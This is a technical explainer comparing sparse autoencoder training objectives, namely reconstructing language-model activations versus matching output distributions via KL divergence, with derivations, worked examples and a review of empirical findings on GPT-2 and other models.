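# Training objectives for sparse autoencoders: reconstructing activations or reproducing the model's output logits

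## What a sparse autoencoder does and the two targets it can be trained on

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one to read its internal state. It takes a vector from inside the larger network, usually a language model, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Ideally, each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as text in French or a mention of a dog. SAEs are a tool in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs.

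Training an SAE requires a standard for judging the rewritten vector. One standard is that it should be close to the original. Another is that the language model should make the same predictions when the rewritten vector replaces the original. A perfect copy would meet both standards, but in practice an SAE always leaves some error, and an error that is serious by one standard may be minor by the other.

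### Activations, logits and superposition

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector called the residual stream for each token position. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. In GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019 that much SAE research uses, the vector has 768 entries and passes through twelve layers. The vector's value at a chosen layer is an activation.

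After the last layer the model converts the vector into logits, one score for every possible next token. The softmax function then turns the scores s into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Single entries of an activation are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others. A readout along one feature's direction then also picks up part of every overlapping feature present on the same input. This interference stays small while few features are present at once.

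If this account is right, an activation is a weighted sum of a few directions from a set that has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Principal component analysis and similar classical methods cannot recover the full set because they return at most one direction per dimension, but an SAE can, at least in principle.

### Encoder, decoder and dictionary

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes how strongly each direction is present in the activation x, and the decoder adds the directions up again:

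z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the bias vectors b and c. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Each column of D is one direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of dictionary directions plus a fixed offset.

Each entry of z, together with its direction, is called a latent. Many papers call latents features, but *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for Google's suite of SAEs on its Gemma 3 models, uses "latents" to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the features that the language model supposedly uses. Whether the latents match those features is an empirical question.

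SAE dictionaries are large. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used 46,080 latents for each SAE on GPT-2 small, sixty times the width of the model's residual stream. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

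### How training keeps the latents sparse

Without some constraint, an SAE this wide could copy its input using thousands of latents at once and explain nothing. Three mechanisms are common.

Early SAEs combined an L1 penalty with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The penalty adds λ‖z‖₁, the sum of the latent values times a coefficient λ, to the loss. Dictionary directions usually have a fixed length of one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the directions. The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, which means that latent values come out too small even when their directions are exactly right. For example, if only one latent is active and its value should be 5, minimising (5 − z)² + λz gives z = 5 − λ/2.

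TopK, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, keeps the k largest encoder outputs on each token and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't need a sparsity penalty, so training no longer pushes the active latents towards small values. The researcher sets the number of active latents directly by choosing k. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

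JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. An encoder output above θ passes through unchanged, and anything lower becomes zero. The loss includes a penalty on the number of active latents. That number changes in jumps as a threshold moves, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and ordinary gradient descent cannot reduce it. McDougall and colleagues follow earlier work in using a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an approximate slope near the threshold.

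Each sparsity mechanism works with either training target. Braun and colleagues used L1 throughout their comparison of the two targets, and *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) used TopK for both.

### Fidelity to what is represented or to what the model uses

The activation objective, usually called MSE for mean squared error, trains the autoencoder to reconstruct the activation vector accurately, regardless of how much its contents affect the model's output. An activation may hold information that the model barely needs for its next prediction but that a researcher looking for a particular concept may still want to find.

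The output objective trains the SAE to preserve the vector's effect on the model's output. The argument for it is that an SAE has limited capacity, with a fixed number of latents and only a few active on each token. Training on squared error allocates this capacity to directions according to how much they vary, but a direction can vary greatly with little effect on the output. Braun and colleagues found one such direction in GPT-2 small. Larger dictionaries also tend to split one latent into several narrower ones. At the extreme, an SAE with a dictionary entry for every data point would reconstruct the data perfectly and reveal no structure. Braun and colleagues concede that the problem would disappear if activations were built from a small, finite set of true features, because minimising squared error would then find those features.

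Researchers had long judged SAEs by how well the model predicts text with the reconstruction inserted. The output objective turns this test into a training target, and a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. Braun and colleagues reply that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of the network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for performance directly. This is persuasive up to a point, but it assumes that the model reaches the same output by roughly the same computation, which a loss that looks only at the output cannot guarantee. Karvonen (2025) gives the same reason for avoiding the output objective alone in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*. Several paths through the later layers can lead to similar predictions, so the reconstructed activation can drift away from the original.

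Braun and colleagues therefore tested a third loss that adds downstream reconstruction, which penalizes later layers' activations for differing from their original values.

### The three losses and one training step of each

The SAE sits at layer l of a model with L layers. The original activation at that layer is xₗ, and the SAE's reconstruction of it is x̂ₗ. The model's original output distribution is y, and its output distribution after x̂ₗ replaces xₗ is ŷ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and S is the sparsity penalty, if there is one.

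| Objective | Loss |
|---|---|
| Activation (MSE) | ‖x̂ₗ − xₗ‖² + S |
| Output (KL) | KL(y ‖ ŷ) + S |
| Output with downstream reconstruction | KL(y ‖ ŷ) + β/(L − l) · Σₖ ‖x̂ₖ − xₖ‖² + S, summed over the later layers k = l+1 to L−1 |

Training lowers a loss using its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The two losses differ most in which computations the gradient passes back through.

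For the activation objective, researchers usually run the language model beforehand, save its activations and shuffle them. Each training step draws a batch of saved vectors, encodes and decodes them, and measures the squared distance to the originals. The gradient at the reconstruction is 2(x̂ₗ − xₗ), twice the error, and it flows back through the decoder and the active latents into the encoder. This step does not use the language model. The loss depends only on the length of the error, not its direction. An SAE trained only this way is called an MSE-trained SAE, or a "local" SAE in the terms of Braun and colleagues.

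The output objective requires passages of text rather than shuffled vectors, because each prediction depends on all the preceding text. Each training step runs the model on the passages twice. One run is unmodified and gives y at every position. In the other, the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations at layer l, and the remaining layers compute ŷ from them. The loss compares the distributions y and ŷ at each position.

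The gradient now starts at the logits, where for KL(y ‖ ŷ) it equals ŷ − y, the difference between the two sets of probabilities. After passing back through the later layers to the reconstruction, it is Jᵀ(ŷ − y), where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If the later layers are insensitive to some direction, J maps that direction to zero and the SAE gets no training signal about errors along it. Where the later layers are sensitive, even a small error produces a strong signal. Attention, which moves information between positions in a transformer, also means that an error at one token can disturb predictions at later tokens, which the loss includes.

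The language model's weights are frozen while the SAE trains. Gradients pass through them, but only the SAE changes. The weights must stay frozen because a model that adapted to the SAE would no longer be the model under study. Chen and colleagues do the reverse, freezing the SAE and training small additions to the language model around it.

Downstream reconstruction needs the same two runs, with the activations of the later layers kept from both. Each later layer contributes its own squared error, which sends a gradient back to the SAE. Braun and colleagues left out the error at layer l itself so that the SAE could discard information the model does not use. However, the residual stream is a running sum, so most of what the SAE drops at layer l will still be missing one layer later, where the loss includes the resulting error. They acknowledge that the added terms may encourage less important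 latents. The weight β also needs tuning. They set it to 2.5 for SAEs at layers 2 and 6 of GPT-2 small and to 0.05 at layer 10, without exploring the alternatives in depth.

SAEs trained through the frozen model are called end-to-end SAEs. Their loss can be KL alone or KL with other terms. A later variant, for example, adds the squared error at layer l and rescales the KL term to match it. These variants can behave quite differently, so a result for "end-to-end SAEs" is hard to interpret without knowing which terms the loss contained.

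### Why the output target is a distribution

People often describe the output objective as reproducing the model's logits. Taken literally, that would mean minimising the squared difference between two lists of scores, which is a poor measure of whether the predictions agree.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the KL divergence is zero, but the squared error between the two sets of logits is 300. An SAE trained on that squared error would use capacity to reproduce a constant that doesn't affect the prediction.

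Subtracting the average logit from each list would remove the constant, but squared error would still give every token equal weight. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and nearly all of them are implausible in any given context. If the reconstruction raises one token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, the log-probability changes by 6.9, giving a squared error of about 48, while the KL divergence is roughly a millionth of a nat (the natural-log unit of information). In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) defines a faithful reconstruction by KL and justifies the choice because changes to tokens that were unlikely under the original model have little effect on KL but would affect a squared distance between log-probabilities.

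One reader of Gurnee's post doubted that SAEs should match the whole distribution, because some differences between plausible tokens may be noise that nobody needs to explain. KL does not distinguish such noise from behaviour of interest.

KL also depends on the order of its arguments:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the reconstruction changes these to 0.99 and 0.01. With the original distribution first, the KL divergence is 1.61 nats, mostly because the second token's probability has fallen so far. With the order reversed, it is 0.64 nats. Putting the original first therefore heavily penalises a reconstruction that gives very low probability to tokens the original model rated likely, while the reverse order is harsher on probability given to tokens that had almost none in the original.

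Papers differ on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. Braun and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Karvonen write KL(ŷ, y), with the modified distribution first, while McDougall and colleagues put the original first. The difference may be partly notational. The KL loss in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, takes the prediction as its first argument and the target as its second, but it computes KL(target ‖ prediction), as explained in the forum thread *KL loss and log_softmax*. A formula that copies the order of the code would therefore look reversed. The two directions nearly agree when the distributions are close, so the choice matters most for very sparse SAEs, whose errors are large.

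### How researchers measure the result

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Other scores mean little without it, because almost any reconstruction improves when it can use more latents. Fair comparisons therefore hold L0 fixed or plot a score across a range of L0 values.

A latent is alive if it still activates on some input, and dead otherwise. Braun and colleagues count a latent as dead after 500,000 tokens without activity, while Gao and colleagues use 10 million. A latent that fires once every two million tokens would probably be dead by the first threshold and alive by the second, so counts of dead latents from different papers are not directly comparable.

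Explained variance measures success at the activation objective. It equals one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on the average. The score falls when a reconstruction has the right direction but the wrong length, even though transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it. For this reason, Braun and colleagues report the score both with and without rescaling.

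High explained variance does not show that an SAE has found the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading SAE designs on synthetic data with known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features.

Cross-entropy increase measures the effect on prediction. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. The increase is its value with the reconstruction inserted minus its value in the original model. KL is closely related but compares the probabilities of all tokens, not just the one that occurred. If the text were sampled from the original model, the expected cross-entropy increase would equal KL(y ‖ ŷ). On human text the two can differ. For example, a reconstruction might preserve the probability of the correct token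 but change the probabilities of the others, which would raise KL and leave cross-entropy unchanged.

Loss recovered puts the same effect on a relative scale. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, give the formula

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the original model's cross-entropy, H* the value with the reconstruction inserted, and H₀ the value when zeros replace the activation. With losses of 3.1, 3.3 and 10.1 nats respectively, the score is 97%. Some researchers substitute the average activation instead of zeros, which gives a different scale, and a very damaging baseline can flatter even a weak reconstruction.

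Seed stability measures how similar the latents are in two SAEs trained with different random seeds but otherwise identical setups. Researchers match each latent in one SAE to the latent with the most similar direction in the other, then average the similarities. They usually use cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A high average suggests that the objective and the data largely determine the dictionary. If the average is low, many different dictionaries satisfy the objective about equally well.

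## When the two objectives agree in theory and when they diverge

The activation objective is a squared error that weights all directions of the error equally. For small reconstruction errors, the output objective is also a squared error, but it weights each direction by how strongly that direction affects the model's predictions. The two objectives can diverge when these weights are unequal and the SAE lacks the capacity to reconstruct every direction accurately.

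### The output objective for small errors

Let δ = x̂ − x be the reconstruction error at one token. Write z for the model's original logits, Δz for the change that δ causes in them, and p and p̂ for the output probabilities before and after the change. Putting the softmax formula into the KL divergence gives

KL(p ‖ p̂) = A(z + Δz) − A(z) − Σᵢ pᵢ Δzᵢ

where A(z) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The derivative of A with respect to a token's logit is that token's probability. To first order, then, A rises by Σᵢ pᵢ Δzᵢ, which the last term cancels. The second-order part remains:

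KL(p ‖ p̂) ≈ ½ Δzᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Δz

Here diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of token probabilities. The right-hand side equals half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. This is why adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss, and why small changes to the logits of very unlikely tokens barely affect it.

The later layers convert the activation error into the logit change. For small errors Δz ≈ Jδ, where J is the same matrix of derivatives as before, also called the Jacobian. Substituting this gives

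KL(p ‖ p̂) ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

G is the output-sensitivity matrix. Its middle factor is the Fisher information of the softmax distribution, a standard measure of how quickly a distribution changes with its parameters. J converts that measure from the logits back to the activation. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to an activation to change a model's behaviour.

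The later layers are not linear, so Jδ only approximates the logit change. The remainder is of order δ², but it does not affect the second-order term of the expansion because it multiplies the first derivative of the KL divergence, which is zero when there is no error. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), a paper on tracing predictions back to input tokens, concludes that G is the exact matrix of second derivatives at zero error, even though computing it requires only first derivatives of the network.

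Reversing the order of the two distributions changes only the third-order and higher terms of the KL divergence. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, shows this by writing the KL divergence between nearby distributions as half the square of a distance, which is the same in both directions. If the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the reconstruction gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the KL divergence is 0.00020 nats in either order, whereas the two orders gave different values in the earlier example with 0.99 and 0.01.

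The first-order term does not cancel for cross-entropy on the token that actually came next, because a small error can make that token more or less likely. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev et al., 2026) perturbed activations and compared the measured changes with the predicted ones. For cross-entropy, the first-order term alone predicted the changes about as well as the first- and second-order terms together. For KL against the model's own original prediction, the quadratic formula predicted well once the perturbations were large enough to produce a measurable divergence. G therefore describes the output objective, but it cannot be used to predict how much a particular error will raise or lower the cross-entropy on a particular token.

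### How unequal the weights are

The activation objective, δᵀδ, has the same form with the identity matrix in place of G. The two objectives rank all small errors in the same order only if errors of equal length cause equal KL in every direction, which requires G to be a multiple of the identity.

G differs from token to token, so the two objectives agree over a whole text only if the multiple is the same at every token. It cannot be the same, because the softmax factor shrinks as the model becomes more confident. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and an error shifts one of their logits by a small fixed amount. The resulting KL is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and 0.0099 when one has a probability of 0.99. The same logit error therefore produces about 25 times as much KL in the uncertain case. The output objective thus penalizes an SAE's errors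 more heavily where the next token is in doubt, while squared distance in activation space does not depend on the model's confidence.

G can also make parts of an error cancel or reinforce each other. For example, two perpendicular directions might raise the same logit difference by the same amount, making all four entries of G in their plane equal to 1. The errors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same squared length, 2, but the second-order KL is 2 for (1, 1) and 0 for (1, −1), because the two effects of (1, −1) on the logits cancel.

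Researchers have measured how far G is from a multiple of the identity in trained models, and the distance is large. Picozzi reports condition numbers of roughly 10⁵ to 10⁷, meaning that the most sensitive direction has at least a hundred thousand times the weight of the least sensitive. Mudarisov and colleagues applied perturbations of equal length along sensitive and insensitive directions, and at almost every layer those along the sensitive ones caused orders of magnitude more KL. They also computed an effective rank from the eigenvalues λ of G, which are its weights along its own perpendicular axes:

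effective rank = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

This equals n when n directions share all the weight equally. In every model tested, it was far below the width of the activation.

Evidence on how the imbalance changes with depth is mixed. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the gap between sensitive and insensitive directions usually widened towards the output. Picozzi found that the advantage of steering with G over steering with ordinary distance was largest in early and middle layers and smaller near the output. The two findings may be compatible because the effective rank also rose with depth, so later layers could have more sensitive directions and still show a sharper contrast between those and the rest.

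Most errors have components along many directions at once, and the components along sensitive directions contribute most of the KL. Ordinary errors of the same size therefore differ in KL by less than an extreme condition number would suggest. If an SAE's errors pointed equally often in every direction, the average KL would be proportional to the average squared error. The two objectives diverge to the extent that the SAE's errors fall on sensitive directions more or less than randomly oriented errors would.

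Steering experiments give some idea of how much the difference between the objectives matters in practice. When Wang and colleagues ran their method with the identity matrix in place of G and matched the intended change in behaviour, the KL on unrelated tokens rose by a median factor of 1.3 on GPT-2 small, 1.8 on Llama-3-8B and 2.5 on Qwen3-8B. Picozzi found much larger factors, between 11 and 127, for KL accumulated over paths of many small steps. Neither range transfers directly to SAEs, because steering vectors are chosen to achieve an effect, while SAE errors are a by-product of compression.

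### A perfect reconstruction satisfies both objectives

If the reconstruction x̂ equals the original activation x, the later layers receive the same input, so the logits do not change and the KL divergence is zero. But zero KL divergence does not imply that x̂ = x, because two quite different activations can produce the same output. Even a large error in the activation leaves the predictions almost unchanged if it lies along a direction to which the logits are insensitive.

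An SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly minimises both errors. The objectives conflict only when the limit on active latents or dictionary size makes perfect reconstruction impossible. The objective then determines which parts of the activations the SAE reconstructs less accurately.

With TopK, the limit constrains the autoencoder whenever activations need more than k directions from the dictionary. An L1 or JumpReLU penalty always constrains it to some degree, because each active latent adds to the loss and must reduce the error by enough to offset that. Under the output objective, a latent that records something the predictions do not depend on cannot reduce the error, so the penalty favours removing it even when the dictionary is large enough to keep it.

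The two objectives can produce different SAEs even when they don't conflict. Suppose k latents are enough to reconstruct the activations perfectly. Training on squared error, if it succeeds, finds an SAE that is also optimal for the output. Training on the output can stop at any SAE that gives the right predictions, including one whose reconstructions are wrong in directions that barely affect the output, because gradient descent has almost no signal to correct those errors.

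In practice the limit does seem to bind. Gao and colleagues had found that the squared error of SAEs on GPT-4 falls with dictionary size along a curve that includes an irreducible term:

error = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

Here n is the number of latents in the dictionary and k the number active per token. The functions A, α and B depend on k. If B(k) is above zero, widening the dictionary alone never brings the error to zero.

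*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) studied how this curve varies across layers. It used 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's suite for its Gemma 2 models, covering all 68 layers across the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions. The curve was fitted at each layer without the constant B, because most layers had too few dictionary sizes to estimate it. The fits were then compared with the shape of the set of activations at that layer. Two properties of the shape mattered in particular: its intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways an activation can vary locally) and its curvature.

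These measures of shape predicted how fast the error fell with dictionary size better than depth alone did, including at layers held out of the fit. The authors also trained SAEs on 150 synthetic surfaces whose dimension and curvature they could vary separately. Dimension determined how fast the error fell, and curvature determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. A sparse sum of straight directions can only approximate a curved surface, much as a few straight segments approximate a circle. B followed the same pattern at the few Gemma layers with enough dictionary sizes to estimate it.

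Zaher and colleagues distinguish this basis–manifold mismatch from an objective–metric mismatch, which arises because SAEs minimise Euclidean distance while G defines the distances that matter for prediction. Activations that are close by one measure can be far apart by the other. In geometric terms, this is how the activation and output objectives diverge. Zaher and colleagues tested only the basis–manifold mismatch and did not compute G for any model. Their results are good evidence that SAEs have to leave some error, but they don't show how much of that error an output objective would move to harmless directions.

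### An example with room for one direction

A small example shows the conflict. Suppose activations vary independently along two perpendicular directions, with means of zero and standard deviations of 3 and 1. The model is much less sensitive to the first direction, so G is diagonal with entries 0.01 and 1. The SAE can reconstruct only one direction and replaces the other with its average.

| Direction kept | Average squared error | Average KL (½ δᵀGδ) |
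|---|---|---|
| First (standard deviation 3, sensitivity 0.01) | 1 | ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Second (standard deviation 1, sensitivity 1) | 9 | ½ × 0.01 × 9 = 0.045 |

An SAE trained on squared error keeps the first direction, because that leaves a squared error of 1 instead of 9. An SAE trained on KL keeps the second, because that gives a KL of 0.045 instead of 0.5. The MSE-trained SAE therefore has about eleven times the KL of the KL-trained SAE, but only a ninth of its squared error.

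The activation objective ranks directions by variance, and the output objective ranks them by variance times sensitivity. The rankings disagree only when the difference in sensitivity outweighs the difference in variance, which here means a sensitivity below 1/9 for the first direction. If that sensitivity were 0.2 instead of 0.01, dropping the direction would increase the output loss by 0.9 nats, and an autoencoder trained on either objective would keep it.

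A direction's variance depends on the scale at which the network represents it. Suppose one layer wrote the second direction ten times larger and the next layer divided it by ten before using it. The model would compute the same function. The standard deviation along the second direction would now be 10 and its sensitivity 0.01, so dropping it would still produce a KL of 0.5 nats. But its variance would be 100, so an SAE trained on squared error would switch to keeping it.

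Picozzi makes this point in general. Any invertible linear change of coordinates that the next layer undoes alters the distances between activations but not the model's behaviour. G changes with the coordinates, so δᵀGδ stays the same. For a TopK SAE, the invariance extends to training solutions, because applying the coordinate change to the decoder and its inverse to the encoder gives an SAE with the same latents and the same KL. This is a strong theoretical argument for the output objective, although in an ordinary transformer the next layer can't undo every invertible linear change. The normalisation before each layer divides the whole vector by a single number, so stretching one direction would also change the scale of all the others.

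### The last layer

The comparison is simplest just before the model computes its logits. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the logits at this point are z = Wx, where the unembedding matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit measures how far the activation points along its row. An activation error δ changes the logits by exactly Wδ, and the squared logit error is

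‖Wδ‖² = δᵀWᵀWδ

The squared logit error is the squared activation error reweighted by WᵀW. The weights are the same in every context, and each token in the vocabulary contributes equally to them. If WᵀW were a multiple of the identity, minimizing the squared error in the logits would be the same objective as minimizing it in the activations.

KL would still differ from both. At the last layer G = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, which Wang and colleagues identify as the covariance of the unembedding rows, with each token weighted by its current probability. Suppose the model considers only two tokens, a and b, with rows wₐ and w_b. Then G reduces to

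G = pₐp_b (wₐ − w_b)(wₐ − w_b)ᵀ

Only the component of the error along wₐ − w_b affects the prediction. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions here, so an error in the other 767 would be harmless in this context. With less extreme predictions, the weight spreads over more directions but remains uneven. Picozzi found that across six models, the five most sensitive directions accounted for about 55% of the total weight at this layer on natural text.

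An SAE would still need more than five directions, because the plausible tokens change from one context to the next, and the sensitive directions change with them. A direction can be left out of the dictionary only if the output is insensitive to it in nearly all the contexts where it varies. The encoder, however, chooses the active latents separately for each token, so it can use its k latents for whatever matters in the current context, to the extent that this can be inferred from the activation. The imbalance within a single context therefore matters more for choosing active latents than for choosing the dictionary's directions, which depends more on the average over contexts.

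The last layer also allows a simple bound on the KL. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted a cheap substitute for a KL penalty when training a model on human preferences, and penalised changes in SAE latents instead. To justify this, they showed that for small changes KL is at most ½‖Δz‖². A tighter bound of ¼‖Δz‖² holds for changes of any size, because the largest eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ never exceeds ½. If M is the most that W can stretch a vector, it follows that

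KL ≤ ¼M²‖δ‖²

Reducing the squared activation error therefore lowers an upper bound on the KL. A small KL does not guarantee a small activation error, because a large error δ that shifts every logit equally gives a KL of zero. The upper bound may also be far above the actual KL, since it covers the worst case, in which the error points along the direction W stretches most and two tokens share all the probability.

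Once the final normalisation is restored, an error that only changes the activation's length also has little effect on the logits, because the rescaling removes almost all of it. The activation objective penalises this error in full, and an L1 penalty tends to produce it through shrinkage.

### Predicting the effect of removing a latent

Picozzi tested the quadratic formula on latents from a TopK SAE with 32 active latents per token, attached to layer 12 of the open language model Pythia-410M. Picozzi chose 71 latents using 18 contexts, and 57 of them were active in a separate set of 18, giving 303 latent-context pairs. For each pair, Picozzi set the latent to zero before decoding, measured the KL over the whole vocabulary, and compared it with ½ δᵀGδ, where δ was the change in the reconstruction.

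The prediction had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL, compared with 0.896 when the removals were ranked by the latent's activation magnitude. The difference was 0.101 (95% interval 0.069 to 0.136). When dictionary directions have a length of one, removing a latent changes the activation by a length equal to the latent's magnitude, so ranking by magnitude is the same as ranking by squared activation error. The test can then be read as comparing how well the two objectives measure a latent's effect on the output.

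G was clearly the better predictor, though squared distance also did well. Squared distance probably did well partly because larger changes tend to have larger effects whatever their direction, so it will correlate fairly strongly with effect in any set of latents whose magnitudes vary widely. The cases where the two measures still disagree matter more for training than this correlation does, because fitting an SAE at its sparsity limit involves choosing between latents of similar size.

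The experiment used one SAE at one layer of a small model. It removed latents one at a time, which keeps the errors small and so suits a second-order formula. It measured the importance of existing latents without training new ones. Picozzi suggests weighting SAE training by this kind of local sensitivity, and some training methods use gradients to approximate such a weighting.

### Large errors and errors at other tokens

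For sufficiently small changes, the formula is accurate in absolute terms as well as in ranking. Picozzi compared predicted and measured KL in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, covering 11 models. The ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

SAE errors are usually larger than that. If an SAE explains 90% of the variance, its mean squared error is 10% of the activations' mean squared distance from their average. Its typical error is therefore about 32% (√0.1) of the typical distance.

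The softmax function alone shows how the formula fails at larger sizes. In one example, three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and only the second logit changes.

| Change in the second logit | Quadratic estimate of KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.00092 | 0.00094 |
| +5 | 2.31 | 2.39 |
| −5 | 2.31 | 0.95 |
| +10 | 9.24 | 6.15 |

The quadratic estimate is the same for a rise and a fall of equal size, but the exact KL can differ greatly. Raising the second token's logit by 5 makes that token dominate the prediction, whereas lowering it by 5 only removes a token that had a probability of 0.24. The estimate also grows too fast for very large changes, because the exact KL eventually rises linearly with the logit change, not quadratically.

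At earlier layers, the network's nonlinearity adds a further error. The third-order term in the expansion has one part from the softmax and another, absent at second order, from the curvature of the layers between the SAE and the output. Picozzi calculated both parts for Pythia-410M on four prompts. The softmax part alone had an average error of 0.345 against a direct numerical estimate of the third-order term, and adding the curvature part reduced this to 0.018. When an SAE's errors are large, G at the original activation can weight them incorrectly, while the full output objective measures their effect directly.

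The formula as given so far also leaves out the errors that attention carries over from earlier tokens. With those included, the logit change at position t is approximately

Δzₜ ≈ Σₛ Jₜₛ δₛ, summed over all positions s up to t

where Jₜₛ is the Jacobian from the activation at position s to the logits at position t. A version of G that uses only the position's own Jacobian, Jₜₜ, misses every other term. It can give no weight to information that the model stores for later. The activation on a person's name, for example, might hold details that do not affect the next word but that the model retrieves several sentences afterwards.

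Mudarisov and colleagues avoid this problem by joining the activations at all positions up to the one they study into a single vector. The derivation stays the same, and G becomes a larger matrix with a block for every pair of positions. The diagonal block for an earlier token measures how sensitive the prediction is to errors at that token, and it is zero if no chain of attention connects the token to the prediction.

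The blocks for pairs of different tokens describe how errors at those tokens combine, which squared error does not measure. Suppose an attention head averages a direction equally over 100 earlier tokens, and the SAE makes an error with a variance of 1 along that direction at each of them. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and their average has a variance of 0.01. If the SAE makes the same error at every token, perhaps because its dictionary lacks a latent for the topic of the passage, the variance of the average stays at 1. The expected squared activation error, summed over the 100 tokens, is 100 in both cases, but to second order the shared error causes 100 times as much KL through that head.

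## How the errors of activation-trained autoencoders change the model's output

How much the two objectives differ in practice depends on whether the errors of MSE-trained SAEs are more likely than random errors to lie along directions that strongly affect the model's output. Gurnee tested this in 2024 by comparing the errors of trained SAEs with random errors of the same length.

### SAE errors and random errors of the same length

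Gurnee ran publicly released SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with 32 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, on two million tokens of text. In one run, Gurnee replaced each activation with its SAE reconstruction, and in another with a random point as far from the original activation as the reconstruction was. Both replacements score equally well on the activation objective. But the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence from the model's original output as the random points did, with a gap at every layer. They also raised cross-entropy two to four times as much.

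Shrinkage from the L1 penalty was a likely cause of the KL divergence, so Gurnee tested length and direction separately. Rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length caused almost no KL divergence. Rescaling the reconstruction to the original activation's length slightly increased the KL divergence, because it also increased the squared error. The divergence therefore came from the reconstruction's direction.

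Another possible cause was that an SAE makes the same error at many tokens and attention adds these errors up. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token and measured the KL there and at the tokens that followed. Both kinds of replacement now changed the output less, but at the replaced token the SAE's reconstruction still produced more than twice the KL of the random error. The same held at the next token for every layer except the last.

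Results for individual tokens varied widely around these averages. Gurnee drew 500 random errors for each of several tokens at layer 6 and compared their KL with that of the reconstruction. Some reconstructions were no worse than a typical random error, while others were far worse than nearly all of them. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too, but rare tokens were no more affected than common ones. The ratio was much smaller, between 0.9 and 1.7, for SAEs trained on the output of attention layers. Gurnee had expected this, since replacing one layer's output disturbs the model less than replacing the running sum of all the layers before it.

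### The choice of random baseline

One explanation Gurnee suggested is that the random errors were an unfair comparison. Suppose activations vary along only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the model mostly ignores the other 500. A random error spreads evenly over all 1,000, so about half of its squared length has little effect on the output. An SAE's error lies mainly in the 500 dimensions that activations occupy, because the SAE learned its dictionary from activations. A small SAE error would then cause about twice the KL of a random error of the same length, even if its direction within those 500 dimensions were random.

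In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tried more realistic directions. They moved an activation in GPT-2 small towards either another real activation or an artificial one drawn from a normal distribution with the covariance of real activations. The model's predictions changed sooner when the target was a real activation. This suggested that even noise with the right covariance understates how sensitive the model is to real content, although they did not test SAE errors.

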